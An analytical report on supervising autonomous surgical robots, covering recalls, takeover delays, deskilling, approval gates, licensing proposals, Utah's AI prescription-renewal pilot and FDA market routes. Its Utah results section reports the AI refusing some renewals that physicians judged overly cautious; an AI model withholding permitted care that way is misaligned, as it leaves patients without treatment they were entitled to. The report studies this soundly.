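A software defect can affect every hospital that runs the same version, whereas a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients. Between January and April 2025, the Australian regulator received 11 reports that a knee robot had failed to warn surgeons when a planned cut risked notching the front of the thigh bone, which makes a later fracture more likely. Only one report described a consequence during surgery, an overly aggressive cut that the surgeon smoothed by hand. Rowe and Rowe conclude that safety alerts can fail too, not only the functions they are supposed to protect.

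Intuitive Surgical had a similar problem with a maintenance check. Screws in some da Vinci arms could bend and eventually break, so the company introduced a test to find them. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), a software error meant that the test did not show technicians whether an arm had passed, and arms that had failed stayed in clinical use. In November 2025 the company told hospitals to stop using the affected machines. The recall covered 219 systems in 30 US states and 16 other countries and territories.

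A supervising surgeon is badly placed to recognise a defect shared by every copy of an AI surgeon. Suppose a fault causes an injury once in 2,000 operations. A hospital that performs 200 a year would see one such injury every ten years on average, and would probably put it down to bad luck. Across 500 such hospitals, the same fault would injure about 50 patients a year, but only someone who collects reports from all the hospitals could see the pattern.

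Shared software has an advantage too, since engineers can correct every robot once they understand the fault. But an update can spread a new defect to every robot overnight. A company can limit that risk by installing the update in a few hospitals and checking the results before installing it elsewhere.

### What the reports can't establish

A report to a regulator usually records that something went wrong while a device was in use, which doesn't show that the device caused it. The patient might have had the same injury without the device, or the surgeon might have misused the device. The reports are often short and written by the manufacturer. Industry submitted 137 of the 140 Australian reports, and manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed.

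Reports also don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or, in many cases, how often surgeons used the device. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in its first three years or so on the market, and at least 100 in the four years or so after its manufacturer added AI. That is roughly nine times as many reports per year. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often in the later period, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident.

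Under-reporting, by contrast, makes the FDA's count too low. Its reports amounted to fewer than 0.6% of the robotic operations performed in the United States between 2000 and 2013, whereas studies at individual hospitals found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average. The number of reports can also rise when patients are in no greater danger. Reports reached about 1,000 per 100,000 operations in 2013, up from an average of about 550 in 2004–2011, while reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly constant at about 83 per 100,000. Perhaps hospitals and manufacturers had started to report more of the minor faults.

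The categories assigned to reports can also mislead. All 11 Australian reports of the missing knee warning described the same software problem, but whoever filed them used four different categories, including "Mechanical Failure". *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) classed 55.7% of 546 events reported in the United States as hardware failures, while such failures were not a majority in the Australian reports. The difference may come from the machines, the operations or how people fill in the forms.

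Reports are good for proving that a failure is possible and showing regulators where to look. They are a poor way to judge supervision, because a surgeon who corrects an error before it does harm may never report it.

### One takeover, step by step

If an autonomous robot tears a gallbladder's artery while freeing the organ, the supervising surgeon has to notice the error, understand what has happened, reach the controls and repair the damage.

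An instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second covers a millimetre in a tenth of a second, so the tear is over before anyone can react. The surgeon then has to notice the bleeding, perhaps without an alarm, since a robot that did not predict the tear may not detect it either. Next, the surgeon must work out which vessel is bleeding, what the robot is about to do, and whether pulling the instrument away would make the tear worse. The surgeon must do all this before stopping the robot, taking control and pressing on or clipping the artery.

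Researchers do not seem to have timed this whole sequence with an autonomous surgical robot. Most of the measurements come from driving, where a car that steers itself asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It cites an analysis that found drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with means in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times were measured from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so they leave out the time needed to notice a silent error and to get out of danger.

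In most studies, a minority of drivers took much longer than the rest to take over, so a system designed around the average would leave them too little time. Better warnings can speed up takeovers. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, a 2020 driving experiment, found that an interface that guided drivers by touch cut the average takeover time from about 8 seconds to 4.4.

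The closest figures from surgery come from emergency drills with teleoperated robots. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* describes simulated cardiac arrests in which the team had to detach the robot from the patient (undocking) and start chest compressions.

| Setting | What researchers timed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, many studies | Request to first deliberate steering or braking | 2.7 seconds |
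| Driving, one experiment | Takeover with an ordinary interface | About 8 seconds |
| Driving, same experiment | Takeover with guidance by touch | 4.4 seconds |
| Simulated surgery | Undocking a da Vinci | 20.8 seconds |
| Simulated surgery | Undocking another robot | 41.0 seconds |
| Simulated surgery | Starting chest compressions, first attempt | 58.2 seconds |
| Simulated surgery | Starting chest compressions, third attempt | 31.8 seconds |

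How much these delays matter depends on which vessel is bleeding. If a small artery bled at 1 millilitre a second, the patient would lose about 3 millilitres in the 2.7 seconds an average driver needs to take over, and about 58 millilitres in 58 seconds. An adult has roughly 5 litres of blood and can easily spare that amount. The greater danger is that blood hides the anatomy and someone clips the bile duct by mistake. But if a large vessel bled at a litre a minute, the patient would lose nearly a fifth of their blood in 58 seconds.

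The surgeon's position matters as much as reaction time. A surgeon already at the console, with the robot's instruments still inside the patient, might take control and grip a small artery within seconds. If the bleeding is too heavy for that, the team has to undock the robot and open the abdomen. The review *Robotic-Assisted Vascular Surgery* warns that a safety feature on some newer robots, which locks the instruments in place if someone removes the camera from the patient, could hinder the team in an emergency. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) notes that no standard protocol for rapid undocking is in wide use.

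Practice speeds up a team. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that 20 simulations of emergency conversion to open surgery cut the time required by 55.2%. Slower conversions also involved more errors, mostly because people did things in the wrong order. In the cardiac arrest study, the choice of robot made no significant difference to how soon compressions started, even though one robot took twice as long to undock. That suggests much of the delay came from organising people. Rehearsal can improve this, but it doesn't help a surgeon notice the original mistake.

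### Attention and skill

Supervision becomes harder as the robot gets better. If a robot made a dangerous error in one operation out of 300, and each operation took an hour, a surgeon would watch for 300 hours on average before seeing one. People are bad at watching for rare events. In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Mackworth described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour.

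Surgery is more engaging than watching a clock hand, but surgical teams show signs of the same problem. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes how bedside staff can disengage when a teleoperated robot leaves them less to do, and how surgeons can become so immersed in the console that they lose track of the rest of the room. In *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, a survey of 152 clinicians, 32% agreed that robotic surgery had harmed their awareness of what was happening in operations, though more experienced users were less likely to agree. The survey collected opinions about robots that surgeons control themselves, and a surgeon who only watches has even less to keep them alert.

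Experienced supervisors may step in later than novices. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) tested people supervising a robot as it navigated a map. Novices intervened at obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling near a wall. More experienced supervisors waited until closer to the point of failure because they expected the robot to recover on its own. Waiting avoids needless interruptions when the worst outcome is a stuck robot, but when a robot is operating beside an artery, it can leave the surgeon too little time to prevent an injury.

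A supervisor also needs the skill to finish the operation. Suppose a surgeon is responsible for 150 cholecystectomies a year and the robot completes 99% of them. The surgeon would operate by hand only once or twice a year, probably on patients whose anatomy was too difficult for the robot. Surgeons trained before the robot arrived might cope for some years with so little practice, but their successors might never have done enough ordinary operations to become competent.

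The most direct clinical evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

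That is a large fall for experienced doctors over a few months. But the study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors spot growths, and manual skills such as controlling a bleed may fade at a different rate. Hospitals could require supervisors to do a minimum number of operations by hand or to practise on simulators. If the robot had better results, though, the patients operated on by hand would bear a small extra risk so that later patients had a competent supervisor.

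### When the supervisor is the weaker surgeon

If the robot is better than the surgeon, some of the surgeon's corrections will be mistakes. Suppose the robot errs in a proportion *e* of its decisions and the surgeon catches a proportion *c* of those errors. The surgeon also overrides a proportion *f* of the robot's correct decisions, and a proportion *h* of those overrides cause harm. If all the harms are equally serious, supervision reduces harm only when

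*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*

If a robot errs in 1% of decisions and a supervising surgeon catches half the errors, the surgeon prevents five errors in 1,000 decisions. But if the surgeon also overrides 2% of the correct decisions, and a quarter of those overrides cause harm, the surgeon introduces about five new errors, cancelling the benefit. With an improved robot that errs in 0.2% of decisions, the same surgeon would prevent only one error in 1,000 decisions and still introduce about five.

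Experiments outside surgery suggest this worry is realistic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

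The result doesn't transfer directly to an operating room. Many of those experiments tested judgements about information on a screen, whereas a surgeon can see, and sometimes feel, things that a robot cannot. In the STAR experiments, human correction helped because a person could see when a stitch had missed. Unnecessary overrides and missed errors also rarely do equal harm. If an unnecessary override adds two minutes but a missed error cuts the bile duct, a surgeon can be wrong far more often than the robot and still protect patients. The most useful supervisor would intervene only on the few kinds of error that people recognise reliably.

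A surgeon's corrections might make a very good robot worse, but nobody has shown that they do. A trial could test this by randomly assigning operations to a robot whose supervisor may override it freely or to one whose supervisor may override it only for listed reasons. No such trial has been run in surgery.

### Limits, stops and approvals

Engineers can make safety depend less on a supervisor's reactions. A workspace limit stops an instrument from leaving a defined region, and a force limit stops it from pushing or pulling too hard. Both act faster than a person. A similar limit on the arm's joints stopped the Seoul team's robot during a procedure on one live rabbit.

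However, a boundary protects the patient only if it is positioned correctly, as the MAKO's overly deep cuts show. If the software places it 3 millimetres too deep, the robot can cut 3 millimetres too deep without crossing it. In soft tissue, the boundary would also have to move with the organ. A force limit can likewise be too high for the tissue, since a pull that healthy tissue tolerates may tear an inflamed gallbladder. The sensors also have to be in the right place. *Robotic-Assisted Vascular Surgery* cites a patient whose leg lost its blood supply after a robotic arm pressed on an artery without anyone noticing.

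A robot can also stop when it is uncertain, but its designers have to choose how uncertain it must be. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 steps are dangerous, and a warning system detects 90% of those but also stops at 5% of the safe steps. It would stop about 54 times in 1,000 steps, and about 11 in 12 of those stops would be false alarms. With 17 steps per operation, as in SRT-H's tests, about six in ten operations would have at least one stop. After a few weeks, many surgeons would probably press "continue" without checking carefully. A less sensitive system would interrupt them less often but miss more of the dangerous steps.

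The timing of the warning matters too. The driving review by Liang and colleagues found that drivers did better when the car gave them more time than they needed to take over, but worse when it gave them far too much. One reason may be that drivers treat a very early warning as a false alarm.

Stopping isn't always safe in surgery. A robot that freezes while holding a bleeding vessel closed should keep holding it, and one that freezes while pulling on tissue should usually relax its grip. Designers therefore have to specify a safe state for each step, and someone has to test the robot in each of those states.

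If the robot needs approval before each irreversible step, the surgeon doesn't have to react in time to stop a mistake. The robot holds its scissors open around the duct until the surgeon confirms that it is the right one, so a missing approval does no harm. SRT-H places six clips and makes two cuts in its part of a cholecystectomy. If the surgeon took ten seconds to approve each, the operation would take 80 seconds longer.

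A surgeon's approval means little if the surgeon has no good way to check the robot's decision. Approval works better as a check if the robot shows the anatomy from two angles and asks the surgeon to identify the duct before showing its own answer. A surgeon who sees the robot's answer first may simply agree with it. Wang, Bai and Ren suggest that a robot should explain its reasoning more fully when its confidence is low or the surgeon asks. This could help, although a plausible explanation can also persuade a surgeon to accept a mistake.

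Data recorded during an operation can protect later patients, though it cannot rescue the current one. A useful record would include the video, the robot's movements and confidence estimates, the software version, every alarm, and what the surgeon did. Investigators could then establish whether the robot misread the anatomy or an instrument failed, which is often unclear from the short reports sent to regulators. Engineers could also run a new version of the software on the recorded images to see whether it would make the same choice. This is only a partial test, because a different movement would have changed the later images.

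### Slow steps and fast ones

The case for supervision is strongest when the robot works slowly, errors are easy to see, and someone can undo them. Suturing bowel meets these conditions fairly well. STAR's operator could inspect each stitch and have a bad one repeated, as happened with about a third of the stitches in live pigs. Without supervision, its joins would very probably have been worse. With Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot, a person also had time to check each planned cut, but had to rely partly on the robot's estimate of where the tumour was.

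The case against supervision is strongest for fast steps that nobody can undo. In the Seoul experiments, the robot grasped, lifted and divided a rabbit's appendix in 15 to 34 seconds. A surgeon watching closely might notice that the robot had grasped the wrong target while it was still lifting. Once the electric current is on, it can do considerable damage in the time an average driver takes to react. A surgeon who is present but cannot act in time is supervising in name only, and may still be blamed.

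Speed is partly a design choice, though. Engineers could make the same robot pause before it switched on the current, which would give the surgeon time to stop it. They cannot do this for every danger, because a robot can tear a vessel during an ordinary pull that nobody listed as irreversible. Requiring approval for every pull would make the robot slower than the surgeon it was supposed to help. For those movements, safety has to come mainly from the robot's reliability, low limits on its force and a team that can control bleeding quickly.

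The distinction also affects how many robots one surgeon could supervise. If a surgeon watches four robots and each independently needs help 5% of the time, at least two will need help at once about 1.4% of the time. When two robots need help with suturing, one patient waits a few minutes under anaesthetic, but when two patients are bleeding, one of them needs another surgeon who is already in the room.

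## What qualifies a surgeon to operate, and could a robot qualify the same way?

Teaching hospitals have doctors operate under supervision for years before letting them operate alone. Supervisors watch trainees closely at first and give them more independence as they improve. Several doctors and policy researchers want clinical AI to be given independence in a similar way, and Utah has begun to try this with repeat prescriptions.

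### How a surgeon earns independence

In the United States, a general surgeon normally spends four years at medical school and at least five in residency, a period of paid hospital training. To get a licence from a state medical board, a doctor must have a medical degree, pass national examinations and complete a minimum period of residency. The licence is so broad that it would not legally prevent a psychiatrist from removing a gallbladder.

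The American Board of Surgery certifies general surgeons who have finished residency, performed at least 850 operations and passed a written and an oral examination. In the oral examination, surgeons describe patients and ask the candidate what to do as the situation changes. Each hospital then grants a surgeon privileges to perform named procedures, often after asking a colleague to observe or review the surgeon's first cases. The hospital keeps reviewing the surgeon's work and can withdraw the privileges.

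These checks depend less on statistics than one might expect, because serious injuries are rare. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year and injures the bile duct in 0.3% of patients would cause about one such injury every three years. A surgeon with twice that injury rate would cause one about every 20 months. Hospitals trust new surgeons anyway, partly because supervisors have watched them for years and partly because a person who has handled many different problems well will probably handle the next one sensibly.

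### Trusting a trainee with one task at a time

Supervisors judge a surgical trainee's readiness task by task. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities, tasks that a supervisor hands over once the trainee can do them safely. The American Board of Surgery introduced 18 of these for general surgery in 2023. One is the care of a patient with gallbladder disease, which includes deciding whether to operate and looking after the patient afterwards.

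The Zwisch scale, which many US surgical programmes use, describes how much help the supervising surgeon gives during an operation. It has four stages, and a trainee learning cholecystectomy might pass through them like this:

1. **Show and tell.** The surgeon operates and explains each step. The trainee holds the camera or pulls tissue aside.
2. **Active help.** The trainee does parts of the operation, such as peeling the gallbladder off the liver, while the surgeon sets up the tissue and directs the movements.
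3. **Passive help.** The trainee leads and the surgeon assists. The trainee dissects to the critical view of safety and shows the surgeon both structures before clipping them.
4. **Supervision only.** The trainee operates with a junior assistant. The surgeon watches and steps in only for the patient's safety.

After residency, the former trainee can do the operation with no supervisor in the room, once a hospital grants the privilege.

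Trainees progress unevenly. On the same day, a trainee may need only supervision to remove an easy gallbladder but active help to remove an inflamed one. Besides dexterity, supervisors consider whether the trainee notices trouble, asks for help early and admits mistakes, because supervisors rely on all three when they leave the room.

SRT-H's experiments most closely match the active help stage of training, since people prepared and held the pig gallbladders while the robot clipped and cut. The robot received no guidance about its movements, so it had more independence than a trainee has at that stage. But a trainee who had only clipped ducts that somebody else had exposed would be years away from operating alone.

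### Proposals to license AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) consider licensing generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, much as states license clinicians. They were responding partly to the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without a human's approval.

*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises a scheme for licensing AI systems. Ideally, a new federal board would issue the licences. The FDA could still assess the systems before they reached the market, selected hospitals would run supervised pilots, and state medical boards could handle discipline. Bressman and his co-authors argue that the FDA's approach to software works best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer, whereas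 one company may build a generative system, a second adapt it and a third add to it.

That argument is weaker for a surgical robot, which one company usually sells for a short list of procedures. The parts of the proposal more useful for surgery are supervised practice and permission for specific tasks. A hospital could adopt both even if no government licensed a machine.

According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter think licensing is particularly important for AI systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a policy group's draft law, cites nurse practitioners and physician assistants as precedents for supervised practice, but it would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what an AI may do. In a hospital,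 by contrast, a supervisor who loses confidence in a trainee can take back the instruments at once.

### A training path for a gallbladder robot

The table lists the human requirements alongside the equivalents Bressman and colleagues propose. The last column applies those equivalents to a robot that would do part of a cholecystectomy, a case their proposal does not discuss.

| For a surgeon | For generative AI | For a gallbladder robot |
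|---|---|---|
| Degree and examinations | Tests of defined competencies | Tests on recordings, models and animals, including arteries that cross the duct and bad inflammation |
| Residency | Supervised pilot at accredited centres | A first series of patients, with a surgeon approving every clip and cut |
| Scope of practice | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Planned operations on adults with little inflammation |
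| Hospital privileges | Local committee decides on use and can switch the system off | Permission to clip and cut, separate from permission to dissect |
| Continuing education and review | Yearly retesting and reports of clinical results | Retesting of each software version; review of the recording after every serious complication |
| Discipline | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or loss of licence | Suspension of the faulty version in every hospital |

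Privileges for individual steps would suit a robot well. A hospital could let it clip and cut while surgeons still did all the dissection, much as a supervisor gives a trainee the easier parts first. Hospitals already commonly ask a proctor to watch surgeons' first cases with a da Vinci robot, which is similar to the supervised series.

The robot equivalent of residency, a series of supervised operations, is less convincing. A resident learns from each operation, but a robot with fixed software does not, so the series only measures how good it already is.

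A review after a complication would also work differently for a robot. A surgeon can explain what she thought she was looking at when she cut the wrong duct, and colleagues can question her. A robot's recording may show exactly where the scissors went but not why. But engineers can rerun the software on the same images or altered versions of them, which nobody can do with a surgeon's memory.

### Where the comparison is weakest

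An examination tests only a small sample of what a surgeon needs to know. Examiners can rely on it because people who have the tested abilities tend to have the untested ones too. A candidate who can explain how to avoid a bile duct injury also knows that a swab left in the abdomen has to come out. A machine can earn the same score without this other knowledge. In the Seoul experiments, a network meant to recognise the stages of an appendix operation usually disagreed with the surgeon about the stage once the experiments moved to live rabbits, a change that would hardly confuse a human trainee.

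Defenders of licensing can reply that testers can examine a machine far more thoroughly than a human surgeon. They can run it on thousands of recorded operations, look for the cases it gets wrong, and then restrict it to patients like those it handled well. This works well for dangers that someone has anticipated. But a restriction protects patients only if someone notices when a case falls outside it, and a surgeon may discover dense scarring only after the operation has begun. A narrowly qualified robot would therefore need a broadly competent surgeon available.

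Software can also change overnight, whereas a surgeon changes little from one day to the next. A hospital can address this by keeping the old version until the new one has passed every test. Surgeons do change through illness, age or lack of practice, and no one re-examines them each time. Bressman and his co-authors suggest yearly retesting, but that would be too slow for software that changes every month, so each update should be tested before use. Even then, the old tests would show only that the update had preserved the abilities they cover. Device regulators have their own rules for updates.

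Identical robots would have a large advantage over surgeons because they could pool their records. If 1,000 of them each removed 100 gallbladders a year, they would complete 100,000 operations in a year, which would take one surgeon 1,000 years at the same rate. Hospitals could therefore soon estimate the robots' injury rate much more precisely than any single surgeon's. Each hospital would still need to supervise a short series of operations itself, because its patients, staff and equipment may differ from those in the shared record.

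Suspension is also harder when many hospitals use copies of the same software. When a hospital suspends one surgeon, colleagues can take over the scheduled operations. If a board suspended software that performed most of a country's gallbladder operations, thousands of patients would have to wait, and they would wait longer if surgeons had lost the habit of operating by hand. The board might therefore hesitate to act on early warnings. A licensing scheme would be credible only if enough surgeons kept operating to keep delays tolerable during a suspension.

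Finally, a machine cannot fear losing its licence, whereas surgeons have careers and reputations to protect and have to face the patient afterwards. One reply is that suspending a dangerous operator protects patients whether or not it frightens anyone, and that a machine has no personal reason to rush. Penalties can deter the manufacturer, but less directly, because an injury that could end a surgeon's career may be a modest expense for a company. Medical boards also have little practice at disciplining AI. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls an action that Pennsylvania's medical board began in May 2026 the first of its kind.

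The robot's lack of general competence seems the most serious of these four differences. Testing rules, staged releases and financial penalties can reduce the other three, but no existing test can show that a robot will respond sensibly to a situation nobody foresaw.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing staged independence on a much simpler medical task. In January 2026, it announced that an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed clinicians. Utah agreed not to enforce certain rules as long as Doctronic kept to a contract, but it did not license the AI. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

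The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI compares this with pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

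Supervision decreases in three phases. Physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision once the prescription has reached the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ on these terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, for example, reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

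The difference matters because the agreement covers 192 drugs. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, physicians would check an average of 1.3 renewals per drug before the AI could issue prescriptions without prior approval. No hospital would grant a surgeon privileges for 192 procedures after 250 operations spread among them. Renewals resemble one another much more than operations do, but a mistake specific to one drug could easily go unnoticed.

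The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score it must reach. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials say the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. That leaves much to their judgement, as it does when a residency programme decides whether a trainee is ready, although the programme has usually watched the trainee for years.

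### Objections and results

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The department's reason was a fair defence of the first phase, but the department did not address the board's worry about what would follow.

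Other critics doubt that renewals are routine. The American College of Physicians argues that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. Drug Topics (2026) carries the objection that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. Bressman, who helped propose licensing AI, calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the subtitle of his article *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026).

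Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a recommendation counts as appropriate when either physician accepted it. But the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it.

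The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the refusals made for clinical reasons and considered the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would make it more useful, but its earlier record would not cover the additional approvals, because the tested version passed those cases to a doctor.

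The physicians who judged the AI worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Agreement between the AI and a doctor is also a surrogate for patient outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. Even if none of the first 250 patients were harmed, that number would be too small to rule out rare but serious harm. This evidence falls far short of supporting Oskowitz's claim, quoted in Becker's, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

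About seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Utah still approved pilots by three more companies in October 2026. They cover pelvic floor exercises, prescription renewals by August AI, and acne treatment by Nolla Health, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it can write new prescriptions, though only from a list of eight creams and gels. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* gives the review stages for August AI.

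| Pilot | Checked before issue | Checked afterwards | Checked later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| August AI, renewals | First 250 renewals | Next 1,000 renewals | At least 5% in each class of drug |
| Nolla, acne | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |

Utah seems to have learned from the criticism. August AI's later checks must include every class of drug. Nolla met the licensing board before winning approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews. Utah also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

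### Why surgery is harder to hand over in stages

An AI that prescribes drugs can refer uncertain cases to a physician with little harm from the delay, because the patient usually has some tablets left and the review takes only a few minutes. If a surgical robot meets an uncertain case halfway through an operation, the patient is already anaesthetised with an open wound, so the surgeon who takes over has to be close by and ready to operate.

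Checking afterwards is even harder to transfer to surgery. If a physician finds a bad prescription renewal the next day, somebody can phone the patient or the pharmacy, perhaps before the patient has taken any of the tablets. A surgeon who sees on video the next day that the robot cut the bile duct can only arrange a repair. A surgical version of Utah's second phase would therefore expose patients to most of the risk of an unsupervised robot, unless a surgeon stayed in the room.

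Utah also let its AI act only after a clinician had done the hardest part, which was diagnosing the illness and choosing the drug. Similarly, a robot that had qualified only in clipping and cutting would have no record of finding the duct and artery safely.

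## What do regulators and technical standards require before a robot may act alone?

Governments regulate surgical robots as medical devices, so a robot's maker needs permission to sell it, but the robot needs no licence. No US rule forbids a Level 4 surgical robot, and none sets out what its maker would have to prove.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from class I, which includes elastic bandages, to class III, which includes pacemakers. Lee and colleagues report that the agency regulates all surgical robots as class II, for moderate risk. A device can reach the market in three main ways.

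In a 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench tests are often enough to show equivalence.

The De Novo route is for a new kind of device that has no predicate and carries low or moderate risk. The FDA grants the request if its general rules for devices, together with any special controls it writes for this type, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Later devices can use this one as their predicate.

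Premarket approval is for class III devices. The maker has to present evidence about its own device, usually including a clinical trial, and the FDA must approve later changes that affect safety.

Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues found, 44 came through 510(k) and five through De Novo, the more demanding route. Even among the seven robots above Level 1, six came through 510(k), including all three at Level 3. The seventh, the AquaBeam, came through De Novo. The other four De Novo robots were at Level 1, so they were new in some way other than autonomy.

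Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical data. These included all three Level 3 robots and three of the four at Level 2, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The FDA seems to have received clinical data more often for robots that did more by themselves, although the seven robots above Level 1 are too few to show that this was a policy.

### A gallbladder robot's application

Suppose a company builds a Level 4 robot for cholecystectomy. The robot chooses a plan and, once a surgeon approves it, can dissect, clip, cut and remove the gallbladder without help.

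Because a mistake could cause serious injury, the company would need an investigational device exemption from the FDA and an ethics committee's approval before testing the robot on people. It would submit a plan for the trial with its results from tests on models and animals, and the FDA could limit the first study to a few patients.

To sell the robot, the company would probably prefer a 510(k), the cheapest of the three routes. It could propose a teleoperated robot as the predicate, such as Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, which the FDA authorised in July 2026 for gallbladder removal and other abdominal operations (Singh, 2026, *J&J enters US robotic surgery market after device gets marketing authorization*). Both robots would remove gallbladders, but a surgeon controls the Ottava from a console. Comparing the two could therefore show that the new robot's arms are steady and its instruments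 sterile, but not whether its software can tell the gallbladder's duct from the main bile duct. Whether it can do so is a new safety question, and the FDA would very probably refuse to call the robots equivalent.

The company could then try De Novo. It would have to argue that special controls could keep the risk moderate. These might include a clinical trial that counted bile duct injuries, compulsory training for supervisors, and a pause for the surgeon's approval before each cut. If the FDA agreed, competitors could use the robot as a predicate for their own 510(k)s, so any weakness in the first controls could be repeated in every later robot of the same type.

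If the FDA decided that no such controls were enough, the robot would need premarket approval. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that Level 4 and Level 5 robots will end up in class III, and Khanna and colleagues argue that more autonomous robots potentially should. But Lee and colleagues warn that the cost and delay of approval could keep out smaller companies and leave behind specialties with small markets.

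A robot that dissects around the bile duct is hard to call moderate-risk, so premarket approval seems to fit better. But the kind of evidence probably matters more than the approval route. A De Novo decision based on a large trial of patient outcomes would protect patients better than a premarket approval based on stitch spacing.

None of the three routes requires the robot to outperform a surgeon. A 510(k) compares the robot with another device. In a premarket approval, the FDA weighs the robot's probable benefits against its risks, so it could approve a robot no better than a good surgeon. It would approve the robot only for stated conditions of use. If surgeons had watched every operation in the trial, the company would have to test the robot separately without a surgeon in the room before it could be approved for use that way.

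### Small changes that add up

A robot could also become highly autonomous gradually. Lee and colleagues call this predicate creep, in which a series of 510(k) clearances, each for a modest change, ends with a device far more complex than the first. They trace the FDA's treatment of surgical robots back to 1993, when the agency cleared AESOP, a robot that positions the surgeon's camera, as a class II device.

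A gallbladder robot, for example, might gain autonomy over four versions. The first holds the camera. The second also marks the duct on the surgeon's screen, and the third moves the clip applier to the mark and waits. The fourth closes the clip unless the surgeon objects within five seconds. Each version resembles the one before it, but the fourth makes a decision that the first left entirely to the surgeon.

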